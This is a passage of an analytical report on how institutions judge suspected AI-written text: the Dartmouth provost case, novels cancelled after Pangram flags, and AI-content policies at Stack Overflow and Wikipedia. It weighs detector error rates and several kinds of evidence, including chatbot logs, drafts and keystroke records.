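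The other piece was the *Post* column. According to Albergotti, the newspaper requires guest writers to confirm that their submission was "not created or manipulated with artificial intelligence or editing software". Schnell's statement to Semafor is hard to reconcile with that rule, even if ChatGPT changed very little of the column. Taken literally, the rule also forbids ordinary grammar checkers, so many other guest writers have probably broken it.

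### Emails as evidence of candour

The committee also checked Schnell's account of the chemistry paper against the records. On 22 September he wrote to Beilock that he had followed author instructions from before 2025 and had not checked the new ones. As he understood them, they required disclosure only when an author developed a paper with AI or used it for substantive edits or translation. He said this did not apply to his paper, though a disclosure "would have been the best approach". The committee found that the publisher had required authors to disclose AI use since at least 2023.

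In a disclosure sent to the journal on 6 October, he said he had used ChatGPT to refine the language, review code and check the paper for consistency, but he did not mention Claude.

A log can show that a statement is incomplete, but not why. Schnell may honestly have thought of the changes as routine corrections, since he read them and the science was his. But he also left Claude out of a disclosure written 11 days after the committee began its work, which is harder to explain. The committee concluded that he "was not forthcoming about his AI use", a finding that does not depend on the Pangram scores in the case.

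### The limits the committee admitted

Beilock had asked for answers by 21 October, less than four weeks after she appointed the committee. The members wrote that reviewing all of his work in that time would have been impossible. They looked for pieces in which a violation would be easy to establish, so their two examples can't be used to estimate how often he broke publishers' rules in the other pieces.

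Schnell handed over his college laptop but not the logs of the personal chatbot accounts he used for his writing. In one prompt, he told Claude that he had asked ChatGPT to write a version of his response to the reviewers. The committee could therefore see that he had used a second chatbot on the same paper, but without the logs it could not see what ChatGPT had produced.

No interview took place either. The committee says Schnell did not make himself available at the time it requested and did not propose another. It acknowledges that information he didn't provide might have affected its findings.

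People may refuse to hand over personal logs for reasons unrelated to guilt, since an account could contain medical questions, family matters or a colleague's unpublished research. Treating a refusal as proof of guilt shifts the burden of proof to the accused. The committee instead listed the missing logs as a limit on its evidence, and it had other records to support its finding about the chemistry paper.

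The committee also said that it was not following Dartmouth's complaint procedures or recommending discipline, but it concluded that Schnell "fell short" of three college policies, including the Academic Honor Principle. The Adelphi ruling showed how much formal procedures matter in student cases. A finding made outside such procedures can still end a career, and Schnell resigned before this one was tested in a formal hearing.

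### What a chatbot log can prove

The committee could directly read Schnell's request that Claude "make the corrections", much as a plagiarism panel can read a copied source. Interpreting the request did not require knowing a detector's false-positive rate. Logs held by a university are also harder for the user to alter than screenshots.

A prompt shows only what someone asked for. The user may have rejected the answer, so investigators should check whether sentences from the chatbot's output appear in the published text. They should also read the whole conversation, because "Write me an introduction" looks less bad if the user then wrote "that's wrong, I'll do it myself".

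Logs can also help the accused, for example by showing that a student pasted in a complete draft and asked only for spelling corrections. But a log from one service cannot show that the student didn't use another.

The institution also has to hold the logs. Dartmouth (2025) announced a partnership in December 2025 to give students, faculty and staff access to Claude. The Dartmouth (2026) reports that an email told the campus about the shared college-wide account only on 30 March 2026. There may therefore be no Claude logs for work Schnell did in 2025.

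This biases who gets caught, because someone who uses the official chatbot leaves records with their employer, while someone who pays for a private account may leave none. If staff learn that the college searches its logs for misconduct, the more cautious ones will switch to private accounts, and the logs will mainly incriminate people who didn't think they were doing anything wrong.

Logs can also expose people whom nobody has accused. In May 2026, The Dartmouth's *Keep your friends close, keep your AI closer* reported that identifiable student problem sets had become visible to the campus through the Claude service. The newspaper could not verify whether this broke the federal law on student records. The exposure came from file sharing, not an investigation, but it shows how sensitive the material on such a service can be. A professor's logs could also contain draft references, grades or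 a complaint about a colleague.

A university could reduce these risks by telling users in advance when it may read their logs, and by requiring a specific allegation before reading them. The search could then cover only the disputed text and the weeks when the person wrote it. Someone other than the investigators could extract the relevant conversations, so the investigators never see the rest. The accused should get the same extract, with enough context to challenge it.

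### A lead that everyone could read

Pangram's flags led to the inquiry but were not evidence for its findings, much as police may follow a lead that a court would not accept. Police don't usually publish a suspect's name with the lead, but two newsrooms published Schnell's name and scores before anyone had examined a log. Semafor did ask for his side first and printed it.

Naming a writer in a newspaper is in effect a penalty, so the newspaper needs stronger evidence than an instructor who only wants to talk to a student. Schnell provided some of that evidence by quickly confirming that he had used ChatGPT; otherwise, Semafor would have had only the score.

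The lead also determined whose records the college examined. Other professors at Dartmouth may well have let Claude edit a paper without disclosing it, but no flagged column drew attention to them. This is relevant to whether the consequences were fair, but it doesn't make the finding against Schnell less accurate.

### Was the outcome disproportionate?

Albergotti, the Semafor editor who first reported the flag, wrote in an editorial that he had hoped for "smart questions, not a shame-and-blame witch hunt" (quoted in Palmer, 2026, *What's Really Fueling Higher Ed's AI "Witch Hunt"?*). He expects people to come to regret their outrage at the use of a tool he considers obviously useful.

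Hendershott (2026), in *Dartmouth Sacrifices Its Provost to the AI Panic*, calls Schnell a scapegoat at a college that has promoted AI for years. She distinguishes between outsourcing thought and refining expression, and says he did the second. The committee did not find that a chatbot had supplied his ideas. But the rules he broke were about disclosure, and at the *Post* they covered any use of AI, so her distinction affects only how serious the breach was.

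The College Fix's *Provost resigned after probe over AI use* (2026) reports that some scholars argue Dartmouth itself lacked clear rules. This objection somewhat weakens the committee's conclusions on college policy, which rest on general standards of honesty and professionalism. It weakens the conclusions on the journal and the newspaper much less, because both publishers had written rules on AI.

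The case for consequences depends largely on Schnell's position as provost. Dartmouth requires students to acknowledge using generative AI in their coursework, and Palmer (2026) reports in *Dartmouth Provost's "AI Dependency" Sparks Backlash* that students and faculty saw a double standard. Warner (2026) made a similar complaint in *AI for Me, but Not for Thee* about a provost who no longer appeared to write his own articles. In Dartmouth's *An Update on the Provost Review* (2026), Beilock wrote that leaders must "model the transparency and human judgment" they expect of students and scholars, and said that resigning was Schnell's decision.

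The committee's finding that he was not forthcoming about his own work is the stronger reason for him to leave his post. A provost helps to uphold the rules on academic honesty, and would find that difficult after such a finding, whereas a late disclosure can correct a paper that a chatbot edited. Losing the job would be much harder to justify for a junior lecturer who had made the same omissions and then explained them fully.

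### A score of 33% at Berkeley

A few days before Semafor's report, Zvezdelina Stankova, a mathematics professor at the University of California, Berkeley, had drawn criticism over a Pangram score. She had written an opinion piece for the *San Francisco Standard* asking the university to consider the SAT again in admissions, partly because applicants now use AI for their essays. The student newspaper ran her piece through Pangram, which scored it 33% AI. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *A Berkeley professor wrote about students cutting corners* that she said she had used AI only to edit. Palmer quotes her as saying that she put about 80 hours of her own work into the piece.

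The score could mean that a chatbot wrote a third of the text or that it reworded a third of the writer's sentences. But the *Standard* allows AI to assist with writing as long as people stand behind every article, so Saunders (2026) concludes in *No One Has Run the AI Studies* that the writer broke no rule.

He also describes the case of Ricardo Hausmann, a Harvard economist who used AI to shorten an essay for the *Financial Times* and said he hadn't known the newspaper forbade it. Stanley Druckenmiller, a billionaire investor, told reporters he writes everything with AI, and the *Wall Street Journal*'s opinion editor defended publishing him.

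| Writer | Pangram score | Use the writer admitted | Publisher's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Druckenmiller | 100% | Writes everything with AI | Defended the piece |
| Schnell | 100% | Refining arguments, checking grammar | Guest writers must confirm they used no AI |
| Hausmann | Above 70% | Shortening the essay | Bars AI in writing; added a note and began a review |
| Stankova | 33% | Editing | Allows AI assistance |

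Druckenmiller and Schnell had the same score, and Druckenmiller admitted to heavier AI use, but only Schnell's publisher had a rule against it. Even a log of every edit could not have established misconduct in Stankova's case. According to Saunders, she still had to defend herself in the press that week, and nobody discussed her argument about admissions.

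## Cancelled novels and the demand that authors prove their drafts

Book publishers risk more than newspapers do when they can't be sure who wrote a text. A newspaper can add a note to a column, but a publisher may have paid a large advance for the exclusive right to sell a novel for decades. In 2026 publishers and literary agents abandoned several novels over suspected AI use, and outsiders often couldn't tell what evidence the publishers and agents had found.

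### *Shy Girl* and a score of 78%

Mia Ballard self-published the horror novel *Shy Girl* in February 2025. Hachette, one of the largest publishers in the United States, published it in Britain that November and planned an American edition for May 2026.

Readers were the first to suspect AI. *A popular horror novel was pulled over AI concerns* (Wall) describes a Reddit post in which someone claiming to be a book editor complained of adjectives before almost every noun, constant similes, lists of three and certain overused words. A nearly three-hour YouTube review made a similar case and drew 1.2 million views.

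Anyone with a copy of the book can test such complaints by counting, but the counts would mean little unless compared with those from horror novels written before ChatGPT.

Landymore reports in *Novel Pulled From Shelves After Author Is Accused of Using AI* that Max Spero, the head of Pangram, ran the novel through his company's detector, which rated 78% of it as AI-generated. Spero had a commercial interest in the result, but Pangram rarely flags long human-written texts, so the score is serious evidence that a machine shaped much of the wording.

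The New York Times then did its own analysis with several detectors. The Week's *Shy Girl and the ‘uncertain new era’ of AI books* says the newspaper found patterns typical of machine text, including gaps in logic and melodramatic adjectives. The newspaper presented its evidence to Hachette in March 2026. The Washington Times (2026) reports that a day later Hachette cancelled the American edition and stopped selling the British one, which had sold 1,800 print copies.

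Hachette told the Wall Street Journal that its American and British imprints had carried out a "lengthy investigation in recent weeks". The timing suggests that the newspaper's inquiry at least hastened the decision, even if Hachette's account is true. Publishers Weekly's *While AI Discourse Rages, Publishing Has More Questions Than Answers* (2026) reports that Thad McIlroy, an industry consultant, finds it hard to believe that nobody at Hachette had known about the online accusations.

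The public could therefore read the complaints about style, the Pangram percentage and a summary of the newspaper's findings. Hachette's evidence is much less clear. The A.V. Club's *Hachette yanks horror novel Shy Girl from shelves* says the publisher concluded that large portions were AI-generated, whereas Wall says Hachette made no definitive statement. *What It Means that Hachette Just Canceled an AI Novel*, from the newsletter countercraft, found it unclear how anyone had determined that Ballard used AI.

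Ballard denied using AI herself. She told the Times that an acquaintance she had hired to edit the self-published version had used it without her knowledge, and that she couldn't give details because she was pursuing legal action. According to countercraft, she had also written in a YouTube comment that a friend "changed a lot of the wording" and that she had no time for a final check.

The score of 78% can't settle this dispute, because a detector would probably flag the novel whether Ballard had generated it or her editor had put a human draft through a chatbot. The best evidence would be the file she sent to the editor, with some independent proof of its date. If that version already contained the flagged passages, her explanation would fail.

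Hachette might have had grounds to cancel even if Ballard's account is true, because it requires authors to submit original work and asks them to disclose AI use. Whether she broke the disclosure rule depends partly on when she learned what the editor had done. Countercraft takes the stricter view that authors are responsible for every edit they accept.

### A manuscript that nobody could authenticate

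Jerry Falade, a Nigerian doctoral student in chemistry at Southern Methodist University in Dallas, was an unknown writer when 14 publishers bid for his crime novel *Call Me, I'll Hide the Body*. Minotaur Books, part of Macmillan, won the auction. Reports valued the two-novel deal at over $2 million, and some put it as high as $4 million, according to Plagiarism Today's *Author Loses $2 Million Book Deal Over AI Allegations*.

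During the submission process, an editor raised concerns about AI, and Falade's agents at Europa Content spoke to him again. His agent Marc Gerald told a trade magazine that Falade gave conflicting answers about his use of AI, according to KERA's *SMU student loses book deal worth over $2 million*. In late July the agents withdrew the book, telling publishers they could no longer "authenticate how the manuscript fully evolved from origin to completion".

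Nobody has established that Falade used AI to write the novel. The agents don't say in their email that he did. Shroder notes in *The Writing on the Wall* that nobody has publicly cited any proof.

Falade denies it and says he used AI only for research. According to SmarterArticles' *Guilty Until Proven Human* (2026), this included asking a model on his own computer about the chemistry of disposing of bodies. He also says nobody asked him about AI, but the agents say they vetted the manuscript with him and trusted his assurances.

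The agents haven't explained how they reached their conclusion, so it is hard for outsiders to know how much the changed answers mean. An author might say "no" when asked about AI because he is thinking of the prose, then later mention that he asked a chatbot some research questions. A change from "I wrote every sentence" to "a chatbot drafted two chapters" would be far more serious.

Plagiarism Today finds it telling that the agents withdrew the book themselves, since this probably cost them a commission of at least $300,000. Their willingness to lose the money suggests that their doubts were sincere, but not that they were right. Europa also has to sell other clients' books to the same publishers, and a scandal after publication might have cost it more than the commission.

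Gerald says the agency never ran a detector. SmarterArticles reports that some trade publications put the manuscript through Pangram, and that a journalist submitted it to detection software without Falade's consent. The journalist reported 46 long dashes and 18 "not X, but Y" constructions. If those counts cover a whole novel of 80,000 words, there is about one dash every 1,700 words, which would be unremarkable in a human-written thriller.

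Enthusiasm from 14 publishers isn't evidence of a human author either. SmarterArticles describes an experiment in which 119 people compared short passages from detective novels by Agatha Christie and Dorothy L. Sayers with rewrites by GPT-4.1. They told them apart correctly 49.9% of the time, no better than chance.

Falade believes race played a part. Katsha (2026) quotes him in *$2M Book Deal for Black Author Falls Apart Over AI Use Allegations* as saying that three Black authors had major deals cancelled or disrupted this year after suspicions about AI. He contrasts them with white writers who admit to using AI and are "still doing fine".

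Three cases can't show whether editors suspect Black authors more often. That would take a comparison with similar manuscripts by white authors, including those that nobody questioned. Writers who openly use AI are a poor comparison because they haven't hidden anything. But when no rule determines which manuscripts to check, prejudice can easily influence whom editors suspect. A publisher could reduce that risk by applying the same checks to every novel before buying it.

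### How the burden of proof moved

Ballard's accusers at least pointed to features of her text. Falade lost his deal because his agents couldn't confirm how he had written his. The burden of proof fell on him, since they didn't have to show that a machine wrote any of it.

SmarterArticles reports that he has time-stamped drafts, notes and dated WhatsApp messages about the book. If he had no such records, that would still be fairly weak evidence against him. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 60% of honest novelists can produce a convincing set of drafts, and so can 10% of those who had a chatbot write the book. If the probability of machine authorship was 20% before anyone asked for drafts, producing them would lower it to 4% and failing to produce them would raise it to only 36%, so most authors who failed would be innocent.

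There is a reasonable case for asking authors for records, since they usually have the drafts and the publisher doesn't. Someone buying an expensive painting also asks who owned it before, and may pay less if the history has gaps, without calling the seller a forger. But novelists need to know about the demand before they start writing, because they can't create honest records after the book is finished.

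A case from November 2026 shows that even extensive records may not be enough. Sara O'Keefe, a London agent, was selling *Wild Horse Country*, a first novel by Kathryn O'Connor Mertens. In a letter to colleagues, which Kathleen Schmidt reproduces, O'Keefe wrote that the author had shared 11 drafts and a notebook of character notes and plot plans. When O'Keefe took her on, the author had denied using AI. O'Keefe had also run parts of the novel through detectors from Grammarly and Winston, and both rated the text human.

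Then a British publisher ran Pangram, which indicated AI generation. O'Keefe heard about this at nine in the morning and dropped the author the same day. The author said she had used Grammarly only for punctuation, grammar and formatting. Entangled Text, which sells writing software, says in *Agent pulls debut Wild Horse Country after a Pangram flag* (2026) that the deals being undone reportedly included a two-book sale in Germany.

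The letter gives neither Pangram's score nor the number of passages it flagged. Both matter for a whole novel, because a longer text gives a detector more chances to make a mistake. At the error rate assumed for deBoer's essay, a human-written book of 90,000 words would have a 26% chance of at least one false flag.

O'Keefe could have used the 11 drafts to trace each flagged passage back and see whether it grew out of clumsier sentences or appeared complete in a single draft. Running Pangram on every draft might also have shown whether grammar corrections had caused the flag. These checks wouldn't have proved authorship, because a chatbot can also write a series of increasingly polished drafts, but they would have been much more informative than one score.

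In mid-October, the Quebec publisher Boréal was still selling Thélyson Orélien's novel *C'était ça ou mourir* despite allegations of extensive AI use, which Orélien denied. Entangled Text's *Quebec publisher keeps Thélyson Orélien novel on sale* (2026) reports that he had admitted plagiarising passages in a short story and an opinion piece more than ten years earlier. That admission is a reason to check his denial, but it is weak evidence of how he wrote this novel.

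Orélien gave up trying to compile evidence that he had written his novel without AI, according to Entangled Text's *Quebec author drops effort to prove novel was not written* (2026). A few days later, Boréal ended its relationship with him. An outside analysis had found AI-related markers in some files' metadata, the hidden information that software stores with a document. Entangled Text's *Canadian publisher Boréal cuts ties with author* (2026) reports that Boréal couldn't establish exactly how he had used AI and thought there might never be a definitive answer.

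Some institutions have stood by their authors. Pangram rated Jamir Nazir's "The Serpent in the Grove", a winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize, as 100% AI. The prize's organisers and the magazine *Granta* still supported the story (Hershberger, 2026, *Commonwealth Foundation and Granta Stand By Short Story After AI Accusations*). An author with a high score can therefore keep a prize or lose a contract depending on who decides.

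### Why publishers can act on weak evidence

A publisher can cancel a book without a court's permission. If the author sues, a civil court will usually decide the case on what is more likely than not, but the author first has to pay for a lawyer and wait. Before the contract is signed, the publisher can withdraw from the deal.

Contracts often give publishers further grounds. The Washington Times reports that most publishing contracts prohibit AI-generated content. Penguin Random House requires "original" work, but it is unclear whether that allows an author to have a chatbot rephrase a paragraph. It also trains its editors to discuss limits on AI with authors. O'Keefe's agency bans its clients from using AI for anything beyond background research, so asking a chatbot to tidy one sentence could be a breach even if the author wrote the rest of the book alone.

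Copyright is another concern. American law requires a human author, and in March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear a challenge to that rule, SmarterArticles reports. According to KERA's account of a 2025 Copyright Office report, AI-generated content can get protection only if a person contributes enough of the expression, and prompts alone don't meet that standard. A publisher could therefore pay millions for a novel and find that others may freely copy parts of it.

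This risk is real but easy to overstate. Copyright still protects the sentences a person wrote, even when they appear next to a machine's, and someone who wanted to copy only the machine's would have to know which they were. Wall explains that British law also gives computer-generated works some protection. Hachette withdrew *Shy Girl* in Britain too, so American copyright law can't have been its only concern.

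Reputation probably mattered more. Rachel Noorda, who studies the book industry, told Publishers Weekly that limits on AI tend to reflect a publisher's market position rather than purely an ethical principle. She noted that Hachette became concerned after readers and reviewers began to object.

Publishers may cancel novels so readily because their own calculations leave out most of what an innocent author loses. Suppose, using invented figures, that a publisher would lose $100,000 in profit by cancelling an honest novel and $900,000 by publishing one that turned out to be machine-written. Under the rule for weighing two kinds of mistake, it would save money by cancelling whenever the probability of machine authorship was above 10%. If it also had to count a $2 million loss to an innocent author, the threshold would rise to 70%.

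In practice the threshold can be even lower, because an accusation may harm sales whether or not it is true. Shroder objects to the whole calculation, asking why some unknown amount of AI assistance should make a novel worthless if more than a dozen publishers thought it was worth buying. Readers who would happily buy such a book may agree with him, but those who want to support human writers would still not be getting what they were promised.

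An innocent author can lose much more than one contract. According to Film Stories' *The book deal*, Falade says his agency dropped him within six hours after the rumours began to spread, and the agency also took the film rights off the market. Ballard said her name was ruined. Wall points out that a cancellation can look like confirmation of guilt even when the publisher is only unsure.

Falade may also find it difficult to clear his name, because his agents said only that they had lost confidence. Even proof that he wrote every sentence would not show that they had lied. Publishing has no equivalent of the complaints body that made English universities reconsider students' evidence. A publisher could provide a basic version of this protection by showing the author the detector report, giving them two weeks to reply and having someone outside the deal examine the drafts.

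### What drafts and keystrokes can show

Plagiarism Today advises authors to write in software that keeps a document's history and to save all their notes. These records are often more useful than another detector score, but each kind cannot show everything about how a text was written.

| Record | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Version history | When text appeared, and whether it arrived in large blocks | Work done in another program; text copied by hand from a chatbot |
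| Keystroke log | Typing, pauses, deletions and pastes | Where the writer got the words they typed |
| Dated notes and messages | That the writer had a plot or character by a certain date | Who later chose the wording |
| File metadata | Which software handled a file | What the software did to the text |
| Interview | How well the writer knows the book and its development | How much a chatbot contributed to a book the writer knows well |

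A version history is most useful when it records small changes over a long period. In the Hingham case, the history showed large blocks of pasted text. A novelist who drafts each chapter in a separate file and pastes it into a master document would leave a similar trace, so an investigator needs to see the chapter files too.

Edit records are also weak evidence of whether the content is reliable. Rosenbaum (2026), in *I wrote The Future of Truth*, says his book went through five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes. He later found 26 faulty quotations that the editing had missed, including some invented by AI.

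Keystroke-logging tools record the writing in more detail. Once a writer switches on Grammarly Authorship, it tracks how text enters a document and reports how much of it the writer typed, pasted in or generated with AI. If the log shows that a writer pasted in 2,000 words at 3:10 pm, an investigator can look for the source of those words.

Inferring authorship from typing rhythm is much harder. People tend to pause and change direction more when they compose as they type than when they copy a finished text. But a novelist typing up a handwritten chapter is also copying a finished text, and a cheat can pause deliberately or use software that types prepared text one key at a time.

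A tool that relies on typing patterns therefore needs black-box tests like those for a detector. Researchers would have to record people composing their own stories, typing up their own handwritten drafts and copying out stories written by a chatbot, including some people who were trying to fool the tool. They would then count how often the tool mistook one group for another. These error rates can't be worked out from individual cases in which someone was exposed or cleared by a log.

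Records that someone else holds are harder to fake than dates on the author's own computer. If Falade discussed a scene on WhatsApp in 2025, the recipient may still have the message, which could help show that he had developed the scene by then. He could still have later asked a chatbot to write it.

An interviewer can ask the author about things that aren't in the finished book, such as an abandoned ending or a character cut after the third draft, and then compare the answers with dated files. This works better than asking for a plot summary, which anyone who has read the novel carefully could give.

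Honest authors can still do badly in an interview, because they forget when they changed a chapter and may describe the process differently the second time. Ballard's account raises another problem. If an editor reworded her sentences and she never checked them, she might be unable to explain them even though the story was hers. An agent who plans to rely on an interview should record it and let the author correct the transcript, so that others can check any claim that the answers changed.

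### Privacy, and writers who keep no drafts

A complete keystroke log can reveal private details as well as evidence of authorship, such as that a writer worked at four in the morning or deleted a paragraph about an illness. A journalist's draft may name a source whom the published article protects. Some writers might also avoid risky ideas if they knew a publisher could read every sentence they deleted.

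Writers can limit this exposure by keeping the log themselves and handing over only the parts that concern disputed passages, which they could give to an independent reader instead of the publisher. But if authors can't sell a novel without a log, keeping one isn't really voluntary.

Many people keep little record of their drafts. Some overwrite a single file, and others write longhand and throw away the pages. A publisher that accepts only detailed records as proof would favour people who use particular software over people who write by hand, without learning which group uses more AI.

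In *Confessions of an award-winning AI memoirist* (2026), Luke Stoffel, a dyslexic author who wrote a memoir with AI, says he keeps detailed records of his work on seven manuscripts, but publishers and agents lose interest when he tells them he uses AI. He also says a detector rated his article 82% AI-generated, although he supplied the ideas and used AI to fix punctuation and test his choices about structure. If disclosure loses an author every deal, other authors have a strong reason to hide similar help.

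### Labels based on an author's word

The Authors Guild in the United States has a "Human Authored" certification for books, which Stoffel says runs on the honour system. The Society of Authors, Britain's largest writers' union, has launched a logo for "human authored" books, which Wall describes as a step towards letting readers know what they are paying for.

The Guild's label therefore depends on the author's word. The Society's logo can't show how an author wrote a book either, unless someone checks drafts or other records before the author uses it. Without that check, a dishonest author could use the logo too.

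A signed promise still has some value because it makes the rule explicit and may discourage people who would stay silent about using AI but wouldn't lie about it. It also gives a publisher clearer grounds to act if a chatbot log later proves the promise false. But signatures don't stop everyone, judging by how many admissions essays were flagged after applicants had signed a statement that they hadn't used AI.

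An author can also sign a false declaration in good faith. If Ballard's account is true, she could have certified *Shy Girl* as human-written before she learned what her editor had done. Labels become unfair if readers treat a missing label as suspicious, since an honest author may not belong to the organisation or may not want to take part.

Jane Friedman, who has written a book on the industry, told KERA that honour systems are "broken". She expects publishers to combine technical tools, human judgement and closer relationships with authors. A writers' organisation could strengthen its human-authorship label by asking for drafts after a credible complaint and withdrawing the label if the evidence showed machine authorship. It would then need to decide how to treat a member who has no drafts to show, for example because they write longhand and have thrown the pages away.

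## How Stack Overflow and Wikipedia moderate suspected AI text

Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, received thousands of suspected chatbot answers within days of ChatGPT's release, whereas publishers usually have weeks to decide about a single novel. The site's elected volunteer moderators banned chatbot answers on 5 December 2022, and the ban was still in force in July 2026.

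Stack Overflow's *Policy* (2026) explains that chatbot answers were often wrong but looked right to anyone who didn't know the subject well. People could also produce them much faster than volunteers could check them. The moderators therefore decided to deal with users rather than individual posts. The site's ban on AI-generated text includes answers that people wrote themselves and had a chatbot reword, and it applies even to posts that would otherwise be acceptable. The company that runs the site backed the ban at first, and let moderators suspend people for up to 30 days on a first offence.

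### The company's new rule and the strike

On 29 May 2023 Stack Exchange (2023), the company behind Stack Overflow and its sister sites, privately told moderators to stop suspending people for AI-generated content. It would accept only a voluntary admission as evidence, and moderators were not to ask for one. Text that someone had obviously pasted from ChatGPT, such as a mention of its knowledge cutoff date, counted as an admission. Moderators could still suspend people who repeatedly posted bad answers, as long as they gave poor quality as the reason.

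The public version of the policy was milder and referred only to a very strict standard of evidence. Moderators and users went on strike in June. In a statement quoted in IT Brew's *Stack Overflow moderators strike after being told to let the ChatGPT flow* (2023), they warned that AI content passed off as human work would eventually "drive the value of the sites to zero". According to *AI Didn't Start the Fire* (2025), they also objected to new restrictions on access to the sites' data.

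### Two estimates and no answer key

Stack Overflow ran detectors on posts from before ChatGPT and found that they wrongly flagged 32% of them, give or take six points. This was a sound way to test the detectors, but it didn't measure how accurate the moderators were, since many of them said they relied on other signs, such as how fast someone posted and whether the style differed from the person's earlier posts.

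The company also found that users in Pakistan received 3.6 times as many suspensions for AI use as their share of activity would predict, while users in the United States received 0.6 times as many. It blamed bias against second-language writers. Moderators replied that people in some countries might use ChatGPT more. Asking moderators to judge posts written in each country before ChatGPT's release would have helped separate the two explanations.

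The company made its main argument in *GPT on the platform*, a June 2023 post by Philippe, its head of community management. Among people who posted at least three answers in a week, the share suspended within three weeks had risen from 0.4% to 6.6%. If each suspended user had posted three AI answers, the site would have received at least 330 a week, but the company estimated that it received only 70 to 100. Taken at face value, these figures would mean that about 70% or more of the suspensions were wrong.

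The lower estimate came from saved drafts. Stack Overflow saves a draft a few seconds after a writer stops typing, so someone who pastes in a finished answer usually leaves fewer drafts than someone who writes it on the site. Many honest people also leave few drafts, so the company used the measure only to estimate totals.

In replies on Stack Exchange, users pointed out that people might have learned to edit pasted text before posting it, which would create more drafts and hide them from the measure. One user had just found an account with 14 apparent ChatGPT answers in an hour, about as many as the company estimated for the whole site in a day. The company's case was also partly circular. Philippe supported the draft measure by noting that it had matched the moderators' actions soon after ChatGPT's release. When the two later diverged, either the moderators had become less accurate or the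 posters had changed their habits, and the draft data couldn't distinguish between these explanations.

Philippe suspected that wrongful suspensions were also driving away frequent answerers, whose number had fallen by 42%. Another user calculated that since ChatGPT's release, the number of frequent answerers had been falling about four times as fast as before, but the number of frequent askers had been falling five times as fast. Suspensions over answers would hardly explain the loss of askers, who could now take their questions to a chatbot.

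The moderators' evidence was also weak. They argued that the company had shown them no proven mistakes, and one moderator could find only three appeals that the company had forwarded to them. In one, the poster admitted using ChatGPT. In another, staff were satisfied that the posts came from ChatGPT, and in the third they agreed only that the person probably hadn't written the answers for those specific questions. But the company said it had received many other appeals that it couldn't verify, and people who were wrongly suspended may have left without appealing.

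Philippe conceded that the company couldn't list the moderators' mistakes, because it had no reliable way to identify one. The company had declined the moderators' offer to take a blind test on posts of known origin. Users were already discussing how to make such a test fair, and one suggested in Stack Exchange's *Timeline for GPT on the platform* (2023) using old human answers that detectors rate as machine-like, because typical human answers would make the test too easy.

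### One strong sign or several weak ones

The two sides reached an agreement in August 2023. Stack Exchange reported that moderators could now remove a post based on one strong sign of AI use or several weaker ones. A strong sign is one that does not occur in human writing. For suspensions, moderators had to start with a warning and increase the penalty only if the person continued.

Staff also had to change how they handled complaints. Internal guidance was almost never to ask a moderator to explain a decision, so staff had upheld decisions by default. Meanwhile, moderators had been sending people to the company because they believed it would investigate. Under Stack Exchange's published interim policy, moderators must be able to tell staff which signs they relied on.

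The list of signs is secret, at the moderators' request, to make evasion harder. As a result, an accused person can't argue that a sign is common in their field or language. Staff review partly makes up for this if the staff know how often each sign appears in human posts. The agreement does require accuracy testing before a sign is added to the list.

The company later tested moderators with screenshots of single answers, some written by GPT-4. Moderators objected that in practice they could also see the question, the posting times and the person's other posts. In *Moderator-run AI detection accuracy experiment results* (2024), Mithical and wizzwizz4 describe a second test that included this context. They rebuilt small question-and-answer sites from the archives of sites that had closed before 2015 and added answers from 2023 chatbots. 33 volunteers, 11 of them current moderators, each judged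 up to 40 posts.

The volunteers were 92% accurate on human posts and 74% accurate on AI posts. A reply to the results counted only verdicts where current moderators were fairly or extremely confident that a post was AI-generated. By that count, the moderators wrongly flagged 2.2% of the human posts and caught 33% of the AI posts, a likelihood ratio of about 15. One moderator made three of the five false flags.

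In 2023 Philippe said that the company would need a false-positive rate below 2% before it could consider any human or automated method. The moderators' 2.2% is slightly above that limit, and with so few posts the true rate could be 4.5% or more. The moderators' rate is still far lower than the 32% the company found for detectors. However, the participants were volunteers, and the chatbots tested are now three years old.

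### What Wikipedia's editors can delete on sight

Wikipedia's volunteers normally discuss an article for a week before deleting it. In August 2025, the English edition allowed administrators to delete some AI-generated pages immediately. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt 'Speedy Deletion' Policy for AI Slop Articles* quotes the reason: the ability to generate bogus content quickly is a problem "if we don't have a way to delete it just as quickly".

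Wikipedia's rule covers pages that nobody has reviewed, and only a few signs count as evidence. One is text addressed to the chatbot's user. A summary on Slashdot gives the examples "Here is your Wikipedia article on" and "Up to my last training update". Another is a reference to a paper that doesn't exist or to a source unrelated to the subject, such as beetle research cited in an article on computer science.

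According to *How Wikipedia is fighting AI slop content*, Wikipedia's guide to the signs of AI writing also lists stylistic habits such as long dashes, curly quotation marks, "moreover" and promotional words like "breathtaking". Under the deletion policy, such features should not be the "sole basis" for deleting a page.

A leftover chatbot phrase is much stronger evidence because people have almost no reason to write one in an encyclopedia article. Suppose, using invented figures, that it appears in 5% of unreviewed machine-written pages and in one of every 100,000 human ones, a likelihood ratio of 5,000. Even if only 5% of new pages were machine-written, a page with the phrase would have a 99.6% chance of being one of them, compared with about 10% for a page with a list of three in the earlier example.

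The phrase is also evidence that the person who submitted the text didn't proofread it. This was the reasoning of the editors who wrote the rule, according to heise online's *Wikipedia responds to AI flood with new rapid deletion policy*. The phrase occasionally has an innocent explanation, such as an article about chatbots that quotes it, but an administrator can rule this out by reading the page.

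A false reference is weaker evidence of machine origin, since people also copy titles wrongly or paste the wrong link. An editor should first look for a real source with a similar title. But the reference is a fault whoever wrote the article, so misjudging the article's origin does less harm than it would if the editor had relied on style.

These signs miss much machine-generated text. Anyone who deletes the chatbot's opening line and checks the references will escape the rule, although they will have done some of the review that Wikipedia wants.

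### The 2026 ban and presumptive removal

Before 2026, Wikipedia's only guideline dedicated to language models was that editors should not use them to create new articles from scratch, according to *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Policies*. In March 2026, English Wikipedia also banned editors from using them to generate or rewrite text in existing articles. Editors may still use a model to copyedit their own writing or to translate from another language's Wikipedia.

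Under Wikipedia's *Presumptive removal of AI-generated content*, once the community has determined that someone has a history of AI use, other editors may undo that person's changes to existing articles without reviewing each one. They may also propose deleting pages that nobody else has contributed much to.

This saves a lot of work, because checking a hundred edits can take far longer than generating them. But a single wrong finding about a person can now lead to the removal of years of honest writing, so such a finding needs stronger evidence than removing one paragraph does.

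The same page on presumptive removal allows editors to restore the text, which limits the damage to the encyclopedia. They must first check that reliable sources support it and fix any problems with tone or copyright, but they don't have to prove who wrote it. The accused person may still feel wronged, since the finding about them stands even if editors restore all the text.

### Forums that act on a score

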